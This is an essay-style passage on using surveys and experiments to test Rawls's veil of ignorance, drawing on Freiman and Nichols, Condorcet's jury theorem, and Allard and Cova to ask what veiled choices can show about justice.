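The main difficulty is deciding which opinions to count. In *Is Desert in the Details?*, Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols studied the idea that people don't deserve advantages that come from pure luck, such as natural talent. They predicted that people would endorse this idea more readily when asked about it in general than when told about a particular person. If the public accepts a principle but rejects its application, a survey can reveal the conflict but can't show which judgment to give up.

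Agreement among veiled choosers, even when widespread, is only as reliable as the process that produced it. Condorcet's jury theorem implies that when 101 people independently judge a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time if each person has a 55 percent chance of being right, but only about 16 percent of the time if each has a 45 percent chance. Veiled choosers all face the same gamble, so if caution misleads them, it will tend to mislead them in the same direction. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which Rawls's method does not presuppose.

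Experiments don't directly refute Rawls, because students in a laboratory know far more than the imagined parties in his original position. Allard and Cova add that Rawls designed the original position to fit our considered judgments about fairness, so evidence about those judgments matters more to his theory than whether students choose the difference principle. If people consistently rejected the principle after hearing the arguments for it, Rawls would have a reason to reconsider.

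Veiled choices can count against a theory that depends on claims about what people find fair or would agree to. They can also show which principles have enough support to be workable. To conclude that a division is just, we would still need a moral argument for treating ignorance of one's position as the right test and for trusting the reasons behind people's choices.
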